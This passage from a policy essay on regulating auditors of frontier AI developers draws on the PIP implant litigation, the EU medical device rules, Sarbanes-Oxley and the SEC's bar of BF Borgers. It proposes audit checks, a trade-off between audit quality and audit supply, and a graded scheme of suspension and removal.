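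Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

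Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. But in 2020 it ruled in other cases that patients could in principle sue a notified body that had neglected its duties, and sent those cases back to a lower court. In France, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, the highest civil court quashed that decision in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent in 2021.

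TÜV Rheinland had official approval and long experience, so a stricter entry test would probably not have caught the fraud. The weakness was in the certifier's duties after approval. EU law now requires unannounced audits of medical device makers at least once every five years.

An AI auditor could apply Schmitt's argument about invoices by comparing a developer's bills for computing power with the training runs it has disclosed. If the bills cover far more computing than the disclosed runs could have used, the auditor should ask what else the developer trained. A rule should require checks like this from the start, because under the reasoning in *Schmitt* an auditor may otherwise have to make them only when it has grounds for suspicion.

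### Strict entry and a supply too small to audit anyone

The EU also tightened its rules on notified bodies after the PIP scandal, and all of them had to apply again under the new medical device regulation. So few had qualified by the time the regulation took effect in 2021 that manufacturers struggled to get their products certified. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028 because it feared that hospitals would run short of devices.

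Losing auditors isn't always harmful. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left the US public-company market after Sarbanes-Oxley. Those that left tended to do worse work than those that stayed, and their former clients got tougher audits from their new auditors. But many other accounting firms were available to take over those clients, and frontier AI doesn't have a similar supply of replacement auditors.

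A regulator has to weigh the quality of audits against the number that get done. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers need 24 audits a year, and each would reveal one serious fault if done perfectly. Five firms meet a strict standard. Each can do three audits a year and finds 80% of faults, so together they complete 15 audits and find 12 faults, and nine audits don't happen. A looser standard admits three more firms, which find only half the faults. They do the other nine audits and find four or five more.

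The looser standard looks better unless the weaker firms are very weak. If they found only 10% of faults, they would catch about one and wrongly give clean reports in the other eight cases. That could be worse than no audit, because customers might drop their own precautions. A regulator should therefore set its minimum just high enough that a clean report is still informative, and use inspection to push standards higher.

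The regulator can also phase requirements in. Capability testing already has official guidance, so the regulator could require a practical test for that function in the first year and wait to require one for alignment testing until a reliable exam exists. It could apply the full rules first to audits of the few developers whose models pose the greatest risk. Temporary substitutes for supervised experience, like the information-security audits in ISO/IEC 42006, help because nobody can gain that experience until someone qualifies to supervise. Each concession needs an end date that applicants know in advance, so that firms have time to train people and can't assume the regulator will extend it.

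### Suspending and removing an auditor

A regulator whose only penalty is removal will rarely use it, especially when there are no replacement auditors. It also needs milder penalties, and the penalty should depend on what went wrong. The table shows one possible scale of penalties.

| What happened | Response |
|---|---|
| The auditor made an honest mistake and corrected it promptly | Publish the correction |
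| The team lacks skill in one function | Withdraw approval for that function only |
| Re-performance keeps revealing poor work | Suspend new audits until the auditor passes a retest |
| The auditor failed to protect a developer's secrets | Suspend at once if the danger continues; otherwise set a deadline for repairs |
| The auditor failed to disclose a disqualifying tie | Suspend, and remove if it hid the tie deliberately |
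| The auditor invented evidence, sold a conclusion or obstructed inspectors | Remove |

The regulator should never act against an auditor for reaching a harsh conclusion or disagreeing with the developer. Developers will sometimes have good reason to complain about an auditor, but they will also be tempted to complain about one who is critical. A complaint should therefore lead to an inspection of the audit, and the regulator should act only on what the inspection finds.

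The procedure could run as follows:

1. The regulator sends the auditor a written notice with the alleged breach and the evidence.
2. The auditor has 20 business days to respond and, for a fault that it can repair, to propose a remedy.
3. If waiting would put people or confidential material at risk, the regulator can suspend the auditor immediately but must hold a hearing within ten business days.
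4. A panel that includes none of the auditor's clients or competitors decides the case and gives written reasons.
5. The auditor can appeal to a court or an independent tribunal.
6. The regulator updates the public list and says which past audits the decision affects.

A rule also has to specify whether a penalty applies during an appeal. When a US audit firm asks the SEC to review a PCAOB penalty, the penalty is normally paused until the SEC decides the case or lifts the pause. This protects a firm from losing its business over a mistaken decision, but clients can go on relying on a dishonest firm for months. A regulator of AI auditors could pause most penalties during an appeal but keep suspensions for dishonesty or security failures in force.

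Removing an auditor also affects its clients. In May 2024, the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, an audit firm it accused of systematic failures in work behind more than 1,500 company filings. The bar took effect immediately, so companies that had done nothing wrong had to find another auditor before they could file new audited accounts. An AI developer whose auditor is removed might need months to find a replacement, and the regulator could give it a fixed period to do so. The regulator could also have a public institute or another approved auditor re-check the removed auditor's past findings, starting with the most important. The old reports should carry a warning until they are re-checked.

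After a firm is removed, the people responsible for its misconduct may start a new one. A removal order should therefore name anyone who took part and specify when, if ever, they can apply again. It should leave their colleagues free to work elsewhere, because the field has too few auditors to exclude a whole team for its director's dishonesty.
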